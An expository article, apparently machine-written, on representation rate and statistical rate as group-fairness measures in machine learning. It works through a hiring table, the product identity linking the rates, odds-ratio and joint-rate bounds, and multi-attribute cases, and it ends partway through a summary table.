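# Representation rate and statistical rate: two measures of group fairness and how each limits the other

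## What the two rates measure

In statistics and machine learning, representation rate and statistical rate measure group fairness, which concerns differences in average treatment between groups rather than the treatment of any one person. Representation rate compares how many members of each group, such as women and men, a dataset contains. Statistical rate compares how often members of each group receive a particular outcome, such as a job offer or a loan. Both rates range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups are exactly even and values near 0 mean they are far apart.

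Much of the interest in the two rates comes from work on classifiers, which are programs that use a description of a person to assign them to one of a few classes, often just "accept" and "reject". Developers train a classifier on records of past cases. If those records contain few women, or if the women in them succeeded less often than the men, the program may reproduce the pattern. Representation rate measures the first kind of imbalance, and statistical rate measures the second.

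### One table of applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm, and the firm accepts 192 of them.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Women | 32 | 168 | 200 |
| Total | 192 | 808 | 1,000 |

The 1,000 applicants are the pool, meaning everyone in a dataset or applicant set before any decision is made. Sex is the protected attribute (often called the "sensitive attribute"), the characteristic whose values define the groups. Acceptance is the positive outcome, and the share of a group that receives it is the group's selection rate. The selection rate is 20% for men (160 of 800) and 16% for women (32 of 200).

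Work on classifiers must also distinguish the true label, which is the answer recorded in the data for each person, from the prediction, which is the answer a classifier gives. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, write these as *Y* and *Ŷ*. In their running example, a bank wants to know which mortgage applicants will repay on time. The true label is whether the applicant did repay, and the prediction is the classifier's guess. A bank can check repayment, but in hiring data the "true" label often records only what an earlier manager decided, along with any prejudice that influenced the decision.

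The arithmetic is the same whether the 192 acceptances in the firm's table are old decisions from its files, which a developer would use as labels, or a classifier's predictions for 1,000 new applicants.

### The published definitions

The two rates first appeared as a pair in a paper by Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2019), *Fair Distributions from Biased Samples*, which Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi developed into a paper for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. They treat a dataset as a probability distribution *p*, so that *p*[*Z* = *z*] is the chance that a person drawn at random from the pool belongs to group *z*. The distribution has representation rate τ (the Greek letter tau, a number above 0 and no greater than 1) if, for every two groups *i* and *j*,

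$$\frac{p[Z=z_i]}{p[Z=z_j]} \ge \tau .$$

For the statistical rate one must first pick an outcome *y*. Let *q*ᵢ = *p*[*Y* = *y* | *Z* = *z*ᵢ] be the probability of that outcome among members of group *i* (the vertical bar means "among"). The distribution has statistical rate τ for the outcome if, again for every two groups,

$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} \ge \tau .$$

The representation rate does not involve outcomes, and computing it requires only the number of members in each group.

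In the firm's table, women make up 0.2 of the pool and men 0.8, so the representation rate is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The selection rates are 0.16 and 0.20, so the statistical rate for acceptance is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

Strictly, these definitions set a minimum, so a dataset that meets a minimum of 0.25 also meets a minimum of 0.2. Soen, Husain and Nock (2020), in *Fair Densities via Boosting the Sufficient Statistics of Exponential Families*, instead define each rate as the smallest ratio over all pairs of groups. Each dataset then has a single representation rate, and τ can be kept for the minimum that somebody requires it to reach.

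"Every two groups" covers each pair in both orders. Women over men gives 0.25 and men over women gives 4, and both must reach τ, so only the smaller ratio matters. An analyst therefore does not need to decide in advance which group is disadvantaged. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) describes the same method in a measure called the p-rule, which takes the ratio of positive outcomes in both directions and keeps the lower.

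With three or more groups, the smallest ratio is always between the groups with the lowest and highest selection rates. If three groups have selection rates of 30%, 24% and 15%, the pairwise ratios are 0.8, 0.625 and 0.5, so the statistical rate is 0.5. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) therefore writes the statistical rate of a classifier as the lowest selection rate divided by the highest. Using the minimum is stricter than averaging over pairs, which could obscure the poor treatment of one group when the other two are well matched. The statistical rate also doesn't show how high the selection rates are. The firm's would still be 0.8 if it had accepted 20% of the women and 16% of the men.

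When τ = 1, *a*/*b* and *b*/*a* must both be at least 1, so *a* equals *b*. A representation rate of 1 therefore means that the groups are the same size, and a statistical rate of 1 means that they have the same probability of the outcome, which is called statistical parity or demographic parity. A lower τ allows some difference. At τ = 0.8, a threshold familiar from American employment practice, the lowest group's probability must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The firm just meets this threshold.

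The word "representation" can mislead here, because the representation rate measures how equal the groups' shares of a dataset are, not how closely those shares match the population. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey of how to find and repair gaps in datasets, cites census figures in which about 7% of the US population is Asian and 75% is White. A random sample of Americans that matched those figures exactly would have a representation rate of at most 7/75, or about 0.09, so a low rate doesn't prove that the sampling was bad. A low rate may still be a problem because, as the survey argues, a dataset that matches the population can contain too few members of a small group for a system to handle them well.

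Celis and colleagues also allow for targets other than equality. In a remark after their definitions, they replace the ratios with separate lower and upper bounds on each group's probability. For example, a user who wanted to match census shares could require an Asian share between 6% and 8%.

### The statistical rate depends on the outcome

For each protected attribute, a pool has one representation rate but a separate statistical rate for each outcome. The firm in the table rejects 80% of men and 84% of women, so its statistical rate for rejection is 0.80 / 0.84, or about 0.95. The gap between men and women is four percentage points for both acceptance and rejection, but the ratio is closer to 1 for rejection because the rejection rates are higher than the acceptance rates.

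Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* that a ratio can show no change in a disparity when analysts code the outcome as an attainment, such as controlled blood pressure, but a change when they code it as a shortfall. The coding also affects the ratio in their trial, which enrolled 1,820 adults with high blood pressure in Maryland and Pennsylvania. In the comparison arm, they estimated that 54% of Black patients and 71% of White patients had their blood pressure under control, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher was 0.76. The rates of uncontrolled blood pressure were 46% and 29%, which give a ratio of 0.63.

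The bad outcome has the lower statistical rate in the trial, while the good outcome has the lower rate at the firm. With two groups and two outcomes, the lower rate belongs to the outcome whose probabilities add up to less across the groups. At the firm, the acceptance probabilities add up to 36% and the rejection probabilities to 164%, so acceptance has the lower rate. When an outcome is rare, a small absolute gap between the groups can produce a very low statistical rate, even though the opposite outcome will look almost perfectly even.

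Soen and colleagues note that, by convention, the fixed outcome is usually the positive one. This is clear for job offers and loans. It is less clear for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants that Celis and colleagues use in their tests, where the label records re-arrest within two years. An analyst has to decide whether *y* stands for re-arrest or for its absence, and the choice changes the resulting rate.

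### Three things called representation

People who call a group "well represented" may mean any of three comparisons, and only one of them is the published representation rate.

The published representation rate compares the groups' shares of the pool. A complaint that few women work at a firm is usually about the make-up of the people it accepted. The 192 successful applicants include 160 men and 32 women, and 32 / 160 = 0.2. This report calls that ratio the "representation rate within an outcome", which is not an established term, though the idea is familiar. *Aequitas* (2018), which introduced a toolkit for auditing classifiers, distinguishes a predictor that selects an equal fraction of each group from one whose positive predictions contain equal numbers from each group. When one group is four times the size of the other, the two conditions conflict. To accept as many women as men while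 still accepting 160 men, the firm would have to accept 160 of its 200 female applicants, a selection rate of 80% against 20% for men.

A milder demand is that each group's share of the accepted should match its share of the pool. Women are 20% of the firm's applicants and 16.7% of those it accepts, so it falls short. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre and draw on audits in the Netherlands that use this test, prove that it is statistical parity under another name. Let groups of size *N*₁ and *N*₀ have selection rates *q*₁ and *q*₀. The test requires

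$$\frac{q_1N_1}{q_1N_1+q_0N_0}=\frac{N_1}{N_1+N_0}.$$

If the selection rates are equal, they cancel from the left-hand side and the equation holds. Conversely, if the equation holds, multiplying out gives *q*₁ = *q*₀. The statistical rate therefore measures whether the groups' shares among the accepted match their shares of the pool, while the within-outcome rate measures whether the groups have equal numbers among the accepted.

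The remaining comparison covers every combination of group and outcome. The firm's table has four such cells, with probabilities 0.160 (accepted men), 0.640 (rejected men), 0.032 (accepted women) and 0.168 (rejected women). The smallest ratio between any two of them is 0.032 / 0.640 = 0.05, which this report labels the "joint representation rate". It is by far the strictest of the three measures, since a value of 1 would require 250 people in each cell. Using these four cells is standard. *Representation Bias in Data* describes sampling methods that divide a dataset by protected attribute and label into the same four, then enlarge two and shrink the other two.

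In their proofs, Celis and colleagues also need more than pool shares. They compare the joint probability of outcome *y* and one group with the joint probability of *y* and the other group. Because the outcome is the same, the total number of people who received it cancels, leaving the representation rate within that outcome, which they do not name separately.

Terminology varies further in other papers. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives every subgroup its own representation rate, which is its size relative to the largest subgroup. In its medical example, patients with mild disease score 1.00, those with severe disease 0.50 and those with moderate disease 0.30. The lowest score, 0.30, is the representation rate of the whole dataset in the published sense. *CLIP the Bias* (2024), which studies models trained on paired images and text, distinguishes "representation bias", tied to first-order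 statistics (roughly, how often a group appears), from "association bias", tied to second-order statistics (roughly, how often the group appears together with something else, such as an occupation). Bargh and colleagues and most of the field use "base rate" for the share of a group whose true label is positive, but *Representation Bias in Data* uses it for the relative sizes of the groups.

### Rates of data and rates of classifiers

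The term "statistical rate" was first used for classifiers, with a different meaning. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) used it for a single group's probability of a positive prediction, called a selection rate above. They used "τ-rule" for the condition on the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest. By January 2019, Celis and Keswani (2019) were using "statistical rate" for the ratio itself. Their *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* defined a classifier's statistical rate as the smaller of the two ratios between two groups. The June 2019 paper then applied the ratio to the labels in a dataset and paired it with the representation rate.

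One pool can have two statistical rates for what looks like the same outcome, one computed from labels and the other from predictions. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that tests its classifiers on 6,000 experienced applicants and 2,000 young ones, a representation rate of 0.33. In the experienced group 2,000 applicants (33%) repaid on time, and in the young group 200 (10%) did, so the statistical rate of the labels is 0.3. One classifier selects 30% of each group, so the statistical rate of its predictions is 1. Another selects 2,600 experienced applicants (43%) and 680 young ones (34%), for a statistical rate of about 0.78.

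Neither figure could be calculated from the labels, and the higher figure does not indicate the better classifier. The classifier with the perfect statistical rate selects 30% of those who repaid and 30% of those who did not, which is no better than selecting at random.

Researchers who work on data therefore report the data's statistical rate and the classifier's separately. Celis and colleagues split each dataset into five parts, built a corrected distribution from four of them and drew 10,000 artificial records from it. They measured the representation rate and the data's statistical rate on those records. Then they trained a classifier on the records and measured the statistical rate of its predictions on the fifth part, which contained original, uncorrected records. The two statistical rates therefore describe different records and count different things. Soen and colleagues write SR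 for the data's rate and SRc for a classifier's. The representation rate does not require this distinction, because predictions do not change who is in the pool.

### Why control both

Celis and colleagues describe earlier methods for correcting data as generally aiming at either the right mix of groups or even outcomes across groups. The firm's table shows why they wanted a method that could do both. If the firm enters every woman's record four times, its files contain 800 men and 800 women, and the representation rate rises from 0.25 to 1. But 128 of the 800 female records are acceptances, which is still 16%, so the statistical rate stays at 0.8. If the firm instead changes eight women's rejections to acceptances, both groups have a selection rate of 20% and the statistical rate rises to 1, but women are still a fifth of the pool and the representation rate stays at 0.25. People who prepare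 a dataset often cannot know which rate will matter to its later users, and Soen and colleagues consider work on the data itself especially important in that situation.

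## When a bound on one rate implies a bound on the other

Each of the firm's two corrections raised one rate without changing the other. In more extreme cases, one rate can be 1, the best possible value, while the other is far lower. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the firm accepts 250 of the men (50%) and 25 of the women (5%). The representation rate is 1, but the statistical rate is 0.1. If instead 990 men and 10 women apply and the firm accepts 20% of each group (198 men and 2 women), the statistical rate is 1, but the representation rate is 10/990, or about 0.01.

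Any other pair of values is possible too, as long as the representation rate ρ and the statistical rate σ are each above 0 and no greater than 1. If a pool has ρ women for every man, and a share *q* of the men and a share σ*q* of the women are accepted, it has exactly these rates whatever *q* is, apart from rounding to whole people. So a minimum for one rate, however high, implies no minimum for the other. To derive one minimum from the other, an analyst needs some further fact about who received which outcome.

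*Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2020) compares its method with an earlier reweighting method that controls the representation rate but, as the counterexamples would suggest, not the statistical rate.

Some other measures of unequal outcomes do depend on group size. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) give a toy case in which 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority receive the positive outcome, while the minority's size varies. The statistical rate is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 throughout. They contrast this kind of ratio with "statistical parity subgroup fairness", which multiplies the gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. If the minority's share is *m*, the result is 0.7*m*(1 − *m*), where lower counts as fairer. That is 0.175 when the minority is half the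 population and about 0.007 when it is 1%, although each group's selection rate is the same in both cases. Multiplying by the group's share makes the measure easier to estimate reliably from a sample, but Foulds and colleagues object that it discounts the groups most exposed to discrimination.

### The product identity

Bayes' rule connects the two rates through the make-up of the people who received an outcome. Write *s*ᵢ for group *i*'s share of the pool, *q*ᵢ for its probability of outcome *y*, and *r*ᵢ for its share of the people who received *y*. If *Q* is the probability of the outcome in the whole pool, the rule gives

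$$r_i=\frac{q_i\,s_i}{Q} .$$

Write the same equation for group *j* and divide one by the other. The overall probability of the outcome cancels, leaving

$$\frac{r_i}{r_j}=\frac{q_i}{q_j}\cdot\frac{s_i}{s_j} .$$

When *y* is acceptance, the group ratio among the accepted equals the ratio of selection rates times the group ratio in the pool. In the firm's table, the ratio of selection rates is 0.8 and the pool has 0.25 women for every man, so there are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 accepted women for every accepted man. The identity also holds for rejection. The firm rejects 84% of women and 80% of men, a ratio of 1.05, and 1.05 × 0.25 = 0.2625, which equals 168 rejected women divided by 640 rejected men.

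Foulds and colleagues publish the identity as an inequality and interpret it as a privacy guarantee. Their measure, "differential fairness", has a parameter ε and requires the ratio of any two groups' probabilities of any outcome to lie between *e*^(−ε) and *e*^ε. The smallest ε that meets this requirement is minus the natural logarithm of the lowest statistical rate over all outcomes, so a rate of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.223. Someone who knows only the firm's pool would put the odds that an applicant is a woman at 1 to 4. They should change the odds to 1 to 5 if they learn that the applicant was successful, and to about 1 to 3.8 if they learn that the applicant was rejected. An ε of 0.223 allows the odds to change by a factor of at most 1.25 in either direction. If every outcome has a statistical rate near 1, an outcome therefore reveals little about a person's group, provided that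 the observer started with realistic beliefs about the population.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the bounds easy to see. For one pair of groups, let *u* be the logarithm of the pool ratio, *v* that of the selection-rate ratio and *w* that of the ratio among the accepted. Then *w* = *u* + *v*. For the firm, −1.609 = −1.386 − 0.223. Reversing the order of the groups only changes the signs, so the rates depend only on the absolute values. With two groups, the representation rate is *e*^(−|*u*|), the statistical rate is *e*^(−|*v*|) and the representation rate within the accepted is *e*^(−|*w*|).

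The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values. Applied to *w* = *u* + *v*, *v* = *w* − *u* and *u* = *w* − *v*, this gives

$$|w|\le |u|+|v|,\qquad |v|\le |w|+|u|,\qquad |u|\le |w|+|v| .$$

Changing the signs and taking exponentials turns the sums back into products. Each of the three rates is at least the product of the other two:

- representation rate within the accepted ≥ representation rate × statistical rate
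- statistical rate ≥ representation rate within the accepted × representation rate
- representation rate ≥ representation rate within the accepted × statistical rate

For the firm, these bounds become 0.2 ≥ 0.25 × 0.8, 0.8 ≥ 0.2 × 0.25 and 0.25 ≥ 0.2 × 0.8. Only the first, the bound on the ratio among the accepted, is exact, because women are both the smaller group and the group with the lower selection rate, so the two gaps compound. If the firm had instead accepted 50 of its 200 women (25%) and 160 of its 800 men (20%), the statistical rate would still be 0.8, but the gaps would partly offset each other. The ratio among the accepted would then be 50/160, or about 0.31, well above the guaranteed 0.2.

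The three inequalities also hold with more than two groups. For the pair of groups with the widest gap in selection rates, |*v*| ≤ |*w*| + |*u*|, and each term on the right is at most its largest value over all pairs. However, the widest gaps may belong to different pairs, which makes the guarantee loose. Suppose three groups of 500, 300 and 200 people have selection rates of 20%, 40% and 30%, so that 100, 120 and 60 people are accepted. The smallest group ratio in the pool is 200/500 = 0.4, the smallest selection-rate ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the smallest ratio among the accepted is 60/120 = 0.5. The guarantee for this last ratio is only the product of the first two, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

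A balanced pool helps to bound the statistical rate if those accepted are balanced too. If the representation rate is at least 0.9 both in the pool and among those accepted, the statistical rate is at least 0.81. To guarantee a statistical rate of at least 0.8 this way, a shared minimum for the two rates must be √0.8, or about 0.894.

### Equal numbers among the accepted

Like balance in the pool, balance among the accepted applicants does not by itself guarantee a high statistical rate. Suppose the firm accepts 100 men and 100 women from its 800 male and 200 female applicants. The representation rate among those accepted rises to 1. But men now have the lower selection rate, 12.5% against 50% for women, so the statistical rate is 0.25, far below the earlier 0.8.

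The same thing happens whenever equal numbers are accepted from each group. Then *w* = 0, so *v* = −*u*, and the statistical rate equals the representation rate of the pool. If a firm accepts equal numbers from each group in a pool with a representation rate of 0.25, its statistical rate is 0.25, however many people it accepts.

This matters where an outsider can see who was selected but not who was available. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, gives online job advertising as an example. Advertisers learn the size and composition of the audience that an advertisement reached, but not who else was using the platform at the time and could have seen it. Suppose half the audience were women and four-fifths of the active users were men. The platform would have shown the advertisement to women at four times the rate for men, but the advertiser might conclude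 that it had treated the sexes alike.

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* also describes a measure that takes the logarithm of a group's desired share divided by its actual share, and it notes that using the measure requires a precise target for each group. If the target is the group's share of the pool, the product identity connects the measure to the statistical rate, because a group's share of the pool divided by its share of the accepted equals the overall selection rate divided by the group's own selection rate. The firm's women score ln(0.2 / 0.167) = 0.182 and its men score ln(0.8 / 0.833) = −0.041. The difference is 0.223, which is −ln 0.8, where 0.8 is the statistical rate. If the target is instead an equal share for every group, the difference between two groups' scores gives the ratio of their numbers among the accepted, not the statistical rate.

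### Comparing the accepted with the rejected

An analyst who knows the composition of both the accepted and the rejected can get a bound on the statistical rate without knowing anything about the pool. Let *q*₁ be the selection rate of the disadvantaged group and *q*₂ the higher selection rate of the other group, and let *R* be the ratio of their sizes in the pool. By the product identity, the group ratio is (*q*₁/*q*₂)*R* among the accepted and ((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₂))*R* among the rejected. Divide one by the other and *R* cancels:

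$$\theta=\frac{q_1}{q_2}\cdot\frac{1-q_2}{1-q_1}=\frac{q_1/(1-q_1)}{q_2/(1-q_2)} .$$

Statisticians call θ the odds ratio, because *q*/(1 − *q*) is the odds of acceptance. For the firm, the ratio of women to men is 0.2 among the accepted and 0.2625 among the rejected, so θ is 0.2 / 0.2625, or about 0.762. The selection rates give the same result. A woman's odds of acceptance are 32/168, or about 0.1905, and a man's are 160/640, or 0.25, so θ is again 0.1905 / 0.25, or about 0.762.

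Epidemiologists have long calculated the odds ratio in both of these ways. The statistical note *Key Measures in Epidemiology* uses the example of a population of 300,000 in which 1,000 of 100,000 exposed people fall ill, against 200 of 200,000 unexposed people. The odds ratio is 10.1 whether one compares the odds of illness in the exposed and the unexposed or the odds of exposure in the ill and the healthy.

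The odds ratio θ is the product of two statistical rates, one for acceptance and one for rejection. The rate for acceptance is *q*₁/*q*₂. The rate for rejection is (1 − *q*₂)/(1 − *q*₁), because the group with the higher selection rate has the lower rejection rate. For the firm, θ is 0.8 × 0.952 = 0.762. Neither rate can exceed 1, so θ can't exceed either of them. If θ is at least τ, then both rates are at least τ, even in a pool of 990 men and 10 women.

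Using the odds ratio as a lower bound also removes the need to choose an outcome, at least when there are only two. In the blood-pressure trial described earlier, the statistical rate was 0.76 for controlled blood pressure and 0.63 for uncontrolled. The odds ratio is 0.48 for both, which is a valid but rather pessimistic lower bound on each rate. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*, a paper on the misuse of logistic models in medicine, warns that readers who mistake an odds ratio below 1 for a ratio of probabilities will overestimate the difference between groups. An error in that direction is acceptable when only a lower bound is needed.

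The odds ratio must be the disadvantaged group's relative to the other group. Men's odds ratio relative to women is 1 / 0.762, or about 1.31, and knowing that it exceeds 0.8 gives no bound. An analyst can identify the disadvantaged group from the compositions alone, because it makes up a smaller share of the accepted than of the rejected. With several groups, the analyst can compute the odds ratio for every pair in both orders and use the smallest.

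The result is useful when only samples are available. An auditor could draw 300 files at random from the accepted and 300 from the rejected, without knowing how many applications the firm received or what share it accepted. On average, the samples would include 50 women among the accepted and about 62 among the rejected. These counts are enough to estimate θ but not the selection rates. Medical researchers face the same limitation in case-control studies, where they recruit people with and without a disease and then look back at their exposures. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006) explain in *Authors' Reply* that such a study cannot estimate the risk in either exposure group directly, so the odds ratio is the only possible estimator.

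#### From the statistical rate back to the odds ratio

A minimum for the statistical rate does not by itself give a minimum for the odds ratio. Suppose a firm accepts 99% of men and 79.2% of women. The statistical rate is 0.8, but the odds of acceptance are 99 to 1 for men and about 3.8 to 1 for women, so the odds ratio θ is about 0.038. The firm rejects 20.8% of women and 1% of men.

A bound becomes possible once some number *p*, below 1, caps the higher selection rate. Suppose that *q*₁ ≥ τ*q*₂ and *q*₂ ≤ *p*. For a given *q*₂, the odds ratio rises as *q*₁ rises, so its lowest value occurs at *q*₁ = τ*q*₂. Substituting this gives

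$$\theta\ge\frac{\tau(1-q_2)}{1-\tau q_2} .$$

The right-hand side falls as *q*₂ rises, as long as τ is below 1. (The derivative of (1 − *q*₂)/(1 − τ*q*₂) has the sign of τ − 1.) Its lowest value therefore occurs at *q*₂ = *p*, which leads to

$$\theta\ge\frac{\tau(1-p)}{1-\tau p} .$$

For τ = 0.8, the guaranteed odds ratio depends on the cap as follows.

| Cap on the higher selection rate | Guaranteed odds ratio |
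|---|---|
| 10% | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.762 |
| 50% | 0.667 |
| 90% | 0.286 |
| 99% | 0.038 |

The firm's figures reach the 20% bound exactly. The odds ratio and the statistical rate are almost equal when outcomes are rare, and *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* gives 10% as the highest outcome frequency at which one adequately approximates the other.

The same formula is used in medicine to convert risk ratios to odds ratios. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on heat thresholds for maternal health* used it to combine studies that reported different kinds of ratio. The odds ratio is RR(1 − P₀)/(1 − RR × P₀), where RR is the risk ratio and P₀ is the risk among unexposed women. The review assumed a P₀ of 7.5%, based on published rates of preterm birth and low birth weight. With that P₀, a risk ratio of 0.8 would become an odds ratio of 0.787. The conversion gives a single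 value because P₀ is a specific risk, while a cap on the selection rate gives a minimum.

Solving the formula for the statistical rate shows that if the odds ratio is θ and no group's selection rate exceeds *p*, the statistical rate for acceptance lies between θ and θ/(1 − *p*(1 − θ)). If an auditor found an odds ratio of 0.762 and knew that the firm never accepts more than 30% of any group, the statistical rate would have to be between 0.762 and 0.821. These limits apply to odds ratios calculated from plain counts. Many studies instead report odds ratios from a logistic regression that adjusts for other variables. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* warns that a simple conversion of these adjusted ratios can exaggerate the gap when the outcome is common and the baseline risk varies a lot from person to person.

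### Balance across every combination of group and outcome

The joint representation rate extends the representation rate to outcomes by comparing every combination of group and outcome with every other. If it is at least τ, the statistical rate is at least τ². This is Lemma 8 of *Data Preprocessing to Mitigate Bias with Boosted Fair Mollifiers* (Soen, Husain and Nock, 2020), a preprint of an early version of the work they later published as *Fair Densities*.

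To prove it, Soen and colleagues rearrange the product identity so that the statistical-rate ratio stands alone:

$$\frac{q_i}{q_j}=\frac{c_i}{c_j}\cdot\frac{s_j}{s_i} .$$

Let *q*ᵢ be group *i*'s probability of the outcome, *s*ᵢ its share of the pool, and *c*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ the joint probability of the group and the outcome. Then *q*ᵢ/*q*ⱼ is the product of *c*ᵢ/*c*ⱼ and *s*ⱼ/*s*ᵢ. The first factor is a ratio of two joint probabilities, so it is at least τ by assumption. For the second, each group's share is the sum of its joint probabilities with the *k* outcomes, so *s*ⱼ is at least *k* times the smallest joint probability and *s*ᵢ is at most *k* times the largest. Their ratio is therefore at least the smallest joint probability divided by the largest, which is at least τ. Since both factors are at least τ, *q*ᵢ/*q*ⱼ is at least τ².

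The preprint introduces the lemma as a case of representation rate fairness implying other kinds of data fairness, which holds only under Soen and colleagues' condition that the rate covers outcome and group together. In their experiments they set the representation rate for sex or race alone, so the lemma does not apply to the corrected datasets. In the published version, the algorithm targets the statistical rate instead, and Soen and colleagues prove a separate square-root guarantee for the representation rate.

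The preprint also restates the lemma as a limit of (1 − τ²)/τ² on the relative gap between groups. At τ = 0.8, one group's probability of an outcome can exceed another's by up to 56%.

### The sharp bound

The bound τ² is often much lower than necessary. The proof loses a full factor of τ at both steps only if group *i* has the smallest cell for outcome *y*, which minimizes the joint ratio, and the largest cell for every outcome, which minimizes the ratio of group sizes. These two conditions cannot both hold when τ is below 1.

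To find the lowest statistical rate that can actually occur, multiply all the cells by a constant so that the largest is 1. This changes none of the ratios. Every cell now lies between τ and 1. Let *a* be group *i*'s cell for outcome *y* and *A*′ the sum of its other *k* − 1 cells, and let *b* and *B*′ be the same quantities for group *j*. The ratio of the two groups' probabilities of the outcome is

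$$\frac{a/(a+A')}{b/(b+B')} .$$

The numerator is lowest when *a* is as small as possible and *A*′ as large as possible, which means *a* = τ and *A*′ = *k* − 1. The denominator is highest when *b* = 1 and *B*′ = (*k* − 1)τ. These four choices do not interfere with one another, because they concern different cells. Substituting them gives

$$\text{statistical rate}\;\ge\;\frac{\tau\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\tau\bigr)}{k-1+\tau} .$$

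Since a real distribution can have exactly these cells, no higher bound is possible for a given τ and *k*.

With two outcomes, the factors 1 + τ cancel and the bound is simply τ. A joint representation rate of 0.8 then guarantees a statistical rate of 0.8, compared with 0.64 from the lemma. A pool of 360 people reaches the bound if 80 women and 100 men are accepted and 100 women and 80 men are rejected. The selection rates are 44.4% for women and 55.6% for men, a ratio of 0.8. The two groups are the same size, so the representation rate is 1 and does not contribute to the gap.

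A third outcome, such as a waiting list, lowers the bound to 0.8 × 2.6 / 2.8, or about 0.743. This bound is reached when 80 women are accepted, 100 are put on the waiting list and 100 are rejected, while the numbers for men are 100, 80 and 80. The smallest of these six numbers is still 0.8 of the largest, but 80 of 280 women are accepted (28.6%) against 100 of 260 men (38.5%), a ratio of 0.743. Because men are now the smaller group, the gap in selection rates is wider than the gap in accepted numbers.

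As the number of outcomes grows, the bound falls towards τ². At τ = 0.8 it is 0.716 for four outcomes, 0.669 for ten, and it tends to 0.64. It always stays above τ² when τ is below 1, since the inequality

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\tau}{k-1+\tau}>\tau$$

reduces to 1 > τ². Lemma 8 is therefore the best single bound for data with an unknown number of outcomes, and it gives away the most in the two-outcome case that dominates work on classifiers.

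### The price of the joint condition

The joint representation rate compares accepted women with rejected men, and also accepted women with rejected women. A high value thus requires the outcomes themselves to be nearly equal in frequency. With two outcomes, the ratio of acceptances to rejections in each group must lie between τ and 1/τ, so each group's selection rate must satisfy

$$\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\le q\le\frac{1}{1+\tau} .$$

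At τ = 0.8, every selection rate has to be between 44.4% and 55.6%, but few employers accept half of their applicants. The firm in the table accepts 19.2%, so its joint representation rate can't exceed 192/808, or about 0.24, however the acceptances are divided between men and women. It would reach that maximum if each outcome had equal numbers of men and women. The statistical rate would then be 1, but the bound would guarantee only that it is at least about 0.24.

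With its actual figures, the firm has a joint representation rate of 0.05. Lemma 8 gives a lower bound of 0.0025 on the statistical rate and the sharp bound gives 0.05, but the actual statistical rate is 0.8. A low joint rate is not evidence of unequal treatment, because it may arise when the groups in the pool differ greatly in size or when the outcome is rare for everybody.

This requirement is unnecessary for the τ² conclusion alone. The proof of Lemma 8 uses the joint ratio only to compare two groups with the same outcome. Comparing total group sizes does not require comparing different outcomes either. If group *j* has at least τ times as many people as group *i* within each outcome, summing over the outcomes shows that it has at least τ times as many overall. So if the representation rate within every outcome is at least τ, the pool's representation rate is at least τ and its statistical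 rate is at least τ², even when one outcome is very rare.

Under this weaker condition, the best lower bound on the statistical rate is τ², even with only two outcomes. Suppose an employer accepts 80 women and 100 men and rejects 10,000 women and 8,000 men. The smaller group is 0.8 of the larger among both the accepted and the rejected. About 0.79% of women and 1.23% of men are accepted, so the statistical rate is 0.643, and it approaches τ² = 0.64 as the numbers of rejected women and men grow in proportion. The joint condition rules this case out, since 80 is far less than 0.8 of 10,000. For data like these, the odds ratio is more informative. It is exactly 0.64 here, and it would be close to 1 if the shortage of women were similar in both outcomes.

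### Several protected attributes at once

Bounds also carry over from subgroups to the larger groups that contain them. Foulds and colleagues prove that if their ratio condition holds for every combination of several attributes, such as sex and race, it holds with the same ε for each attribute alone. This is because a group's selection rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates. The rate for all women, for example, lies between the lowest and highest rates for women of each race, so merging subgroups cannot produce a gap wider than the widest gap between subgroups.

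The example is university admissions, with figures adapted from a well-known medical dataset on kidney stones. Applicants of gender A have the higher admission rate within each of two races (93.1% against 86.7%, and 73.0% against 68.8%), but applicants of gender B have the higher rate overall (82.6% against 78.0%). This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Even with the reversal, the statistical rate for admission is lower across the four combinations of race and gender (0.74) than between races (0.82) or between genders (0.94).

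A lower bound on the statistical rate across combinations of attributes implies the same bound for each attribute, but the converse is false. Suppose four groups of equal size apply, and an employer accepts 40% of White men and Black women but 10% of White women and Black men. The selection rate is 25% for each sex and each race, so the statistical rate is 1 for both attributes, but it is only 0.25 across the four combinations.

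Foulds and colleagues state a similar theorem for departments: if the condition holds within every department of a university, it holds with the same ε for the university as a whole. This is false in general without the added assumption that the groups apply to the departments in the same proportions. Suppose one department admits 80% of both men and women and another admits 20% of both, so that each has a statistical rate of 1. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 68 men and 32 women, for a statistical rate of 0.47. The theorem about combined attributes avoids this problem because its condition compares every subgroup with every other, whereas a condition within each department doesn't limit how much admission rates differ between departments.

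### Premises and conclusions

In the table, "odds ratio" means the disadvantaged group's odds of the outcome divided by the other group's, and *k* is the number of outcomes. In the last column, every minimum in the premise is 0.8.

| Premise | Conclusion | Value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rate ≥ τ | No bound on the statistical rate | None |
| Statistical rate ≥ τ | No bound on the representation rate | None |
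| Representation rate within the accepted ≥ τ | No bound on the statistical rate | None |
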